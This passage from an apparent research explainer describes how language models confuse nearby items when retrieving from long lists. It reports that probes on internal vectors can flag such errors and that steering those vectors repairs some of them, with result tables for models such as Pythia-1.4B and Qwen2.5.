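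score = w_P · N(i; p, σ²) + w_L · [i = l] + w_R · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is largest towards the middle of the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and the w terms are weights fitted to the model's behaviour. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

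The formula shows why errors should fall on neighbouring clauses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bell curve adds 4 to the right clause's score and 3.5 to the next one's. Position alone then favours the right clause by odds of about 5 to 3. If the lexical mechanism adds another 3 to the right clause's score, the odds rise to 33 to 1. When that mechanism fails, the odds return to about 5 to 3 and the neighbour becomes a likely error, while a clause ten places away remains unlikely.

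For Gemma 2 2B, the formula's probabilities agreed with the model's at about 95 per cent, where 100 per cent means they are identical. A formula that used only an exact position scored 44 per cent, less than the 50 per cent for treating all 20 clauses as equally likely. Replacing the bell curve with an exact position, while keeping the other two mechanisms, lowered agreement to 85 per cent. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters showed similar trends.

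The 95 per cent figure applies to the model's average probabilities, not to individual answers. The researchers averaged over 150 interventions for each combination of p, l and r, which removes most of the differences between prompts. The interventions also made the mechanisms point to different answers, whereas in an ordinary prompt they point to the same one. The formula is therefore better at describing where wrong answers tend to fall than at predicting a particular one.

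Adding up to 500 tokens of ordinary filler text after each clause, or about 10,000 in total, weakened the lexical mechanism and made the positional one more blurred. With the most filler, the positional mechanism gave almost no information about clauses in the first half of the list, apart from the first. This may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long prompts.

In these experiments, models blur position rather than meaning. They confuse Joe with Pete because the two clauses are close together, even if the names and favourite foods have nothing in common. This loss of detail still produces predictable errors, but it differs from the blurring of meaning that would let a model extend a pattern from "physician" to "doctor".

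The formula assumes that the lexical mechanism never confuses similar words. But the experiments did little to test this, because every item in the lists was distinct. A list of 20 people and their animals could test for confusion between both names and positions if it put Marian Holt and Marion Holt far apart. When asked about Marion, a model that confuses similar names should answer with Marian's bees, while one that confuses positions should answer with the animal of the person just before or after Marion.

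### Detecting a wrong answer

A user who sees only the final answer often has no warning that it is wrong. Chattaraj and Raj analysed 15,162 incorrect retrievals from 54 models, 15 of which had not completed every level of the test, and report that more than 97 per cent carried no sign of uncertainty. This figure seems to count only explicit refusals as signs of uncertainty. Another model, acting as a judge, found refusals in 8.6 per cent of the cases where a model failed to return the latest value and in none where it failed to return the first value. Refusals therefore made up about 2 per cent of all errors.

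The errors are more visible than that suggests. In nearly half of them, the model gave no value for the category, which a user could notice. The rest, slightly more than half, are harder to detect because the model returned a real value of the right category from the wrong place in the list, and nothing in the answer distinguishes it from a correct one.

The model's internal vectors may contain a better warning. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested this with 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained eight nouns paired with eight action words, then 64 random tokens, then a question about which action word was paired with one of the nouns. The pairs changed from prompt to prompt, so the models could not rely on pairs learned in training.

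A linear probe was trained to read the correct word from the residual stream at the last token, then tested on unseen prompts. When the model answered wrongly, the probe identified the correct word at a median rate of 29 per cent across 14 models, compared with 12.5 per cent for choosing among the eight words at random. The other two models made too few errors to measure this rate.

A probe could beat chance by picking the most recent word or using some other pattern in the list. To check for this, the researchers kept each list the same and asked about all eight nouns in turn. A probe whose answer didn't depend on the question would be right one time in eight. In 15 of the 16 models, the probe did better than that, so it was using information about the noun in the question. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

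| Model | Model's own accuracy | Probe, all eight nouns in turn | Probe, when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53.5 | 75.2 | 65.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 25.9 | 71.4 | 63.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 68.7 | 74.6 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1 | 51.5 | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 27.3 | 21.3 | 13.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 10.9 | 10.9 | 7.7 |

In Pythia-1.4B, the probe was right far more often than the model, which is strong evidence that the model had information it didn't use. The evidence from Qwen2.5-7B is weaker because the probe was no more accurate overall than the model, and two imperfect predictors that use the same vector will each sometimes be right when the other is wrong. In the last two models, the probe found almost nothing on the prompts the models got wrong.

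The number of items may matter too. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe found the right word on 22 per cent of failed prompts. Karim and colleagues reported 74 per cent for the same model with only two keys, but the two tests also differ in other ways, including the filler text and how the probe was trained.

To use the probe as a warning, the researchers compared its answer with the model's. The warning score is the probe's confidence, made negative if the two answers differ. A probe that is 90 per cent confident therefore gives a score of 0.9 when it agrees with the model and −0.9 when it disagrees.

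They evaluated this score with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative score gives 0.5, and one that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one gives 1.

The probe's agreement with the model distinguished correct answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.079 on average. Given 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, it would put about eight more pairs in the right order. The probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's, because the probe is often confident and right when the model is wrong.

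The new score beat entropy by only 0.025, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.025 to 0.078, so the two may be equally good. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, and it needs no probe or training data. A developer who can see the model's probabilities might therefore gain little from building a probe just to detect errors.

The warning carried over to some new conditions. In six models, the same probe still outperformed the model's confidence by an average of 0.100 when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of filler. When they changed two of these at once, the probe did worse than the model's confidence in one of the six.

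### Repairing the answer

A probe can do something that entropy can't, which is to suggest a replacement. Ravulapalli and colleagues used this to steer the model, changing its internal vector so that its answer would move towards the probe's. The method has four steps:

1. From training prompts, compute the average vector for each possible answer at the chosen layer.
2. On a new prompt, compare the model's answer with the probe's.
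3. If they differ, subtract the average vector for the model's answer from the average for the probe's, and scale the difference to half the length of the current vector.
4. Add the result to the vector at the last token and let the remaining layers run.

No step uses the correct answer to the new prompt. The test used six pairs and 256 tokens of filler resembling computer code. Accuracy rose in all eight steered models, by an average of 16.8 points (95 per cent interval 6.6 to 28.0). The table gives results for five of the models, in per cent.

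| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3 | 75.2 | 67 | 93 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7 | 76.0 | 63 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0 | 41.5 | 31 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7 | 28.7 | 10 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0 | 89.7 | 52 | 94 |

Steering also makes some correct answers wrong, because the probe can be mistaken on questions the model already gets right. This happened to more than a third of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct answers. Its accuracy still rose, but only because it started with more than twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

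Pushing the vector by the same amount in a random direction repaired 2 to 18 per cent of the errors, so most of the benefit came from the direction. Steering towards the known correct answer repaired 94 per cent of the errors in Pythia-1.4B but only 18 per cent in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Even a perfect probe would not have helped much in DeepSeek-Coder, because changing the vector at that layer had little effect on the answer.

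In another experiment, the researchers wrote the probe's answer into the prompt before the question, without changing the model's vectors. Average accuracy across six models rose by 20.5 points. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B gained the most, going from 28 to 69 per cent. This gain is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that a probe found the right word in only 14 per cent of the cases where this model was wrong. The researchers didn't keep records of the individual prompts in this experiment, and they base their causal claim on the steering.

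Other attempts at repair have been less successful. A separate implementation with a fixed layer and strength repaired at most 19 per cent of the errors in four small models from outside the Pythia family. Ravulapalli and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers, one on hallucinations and one on a clinical task, in which probes detected errors but steering failed to correct them. Their own task is artificial, with single-token answers, and the models are small by current standards. The method also requires access to the model's internal vectors, which users of most commercial models don't have.

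### What successful and failed probes imply

The repairs corrected most of the wrong answers in Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2-7B, and the only outside information they added was what the probe had learned about how to read the vectors. Some confusions are therefore failures to use information that is still present in the model, so lossy storage cannot explain all of them.

Blurred matching could still start such an error. If an attention head gives slightly more weight to Marian's bees than to Marion's goats, the model may answer "bees" while a probe still finds "goats" in the same vector. The probe's result shows that the right answer reached the last token, but the head may still have matched the names imprecisely.

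The cause of the remaining failure is also unclear. Ravulapalli and colleagues found that later layers' sensitivity to the direction that carries the right answer was no lower on the prompts the model got wrong, so a loss of sensitivity does not seem to explain the failure.

Probes worked much less well when a later instruction in the prompt replaced an earlier pairing, as in the update lists. On the prompts the models got wrong, the probe's accuracy was close to the baseline. Telling the models that later instructions replace earlier ones did not help, and Wang and Sun also found that telling models to ignore old values made little difference. So the repair method would probably not work on this kind of confusion.

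The model may still hold the latest value even when a linear probe fails to find it. A linear probe adds up the numbers in a vector with fixed weights, so it can miss information that depends on how the numbers relate to each other. Suppose two of the numbers are each 1 or −1, and the right answer is "bees" if they are equal and "goats" if they differ. Those two numbers determine the answer, but a linear probe trained in the usual way does no better than guessing.

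The probe also covered only the last token. The latest value still has its own vector earlier in the prompt, and an attention head could retrieve it if it could reliably distinguish new values from old ones. A probe at those earlier positions could test whether the vectors record which value came last. If they do, the problem is retrieval, and a repair should act on the attention heads that perform it.
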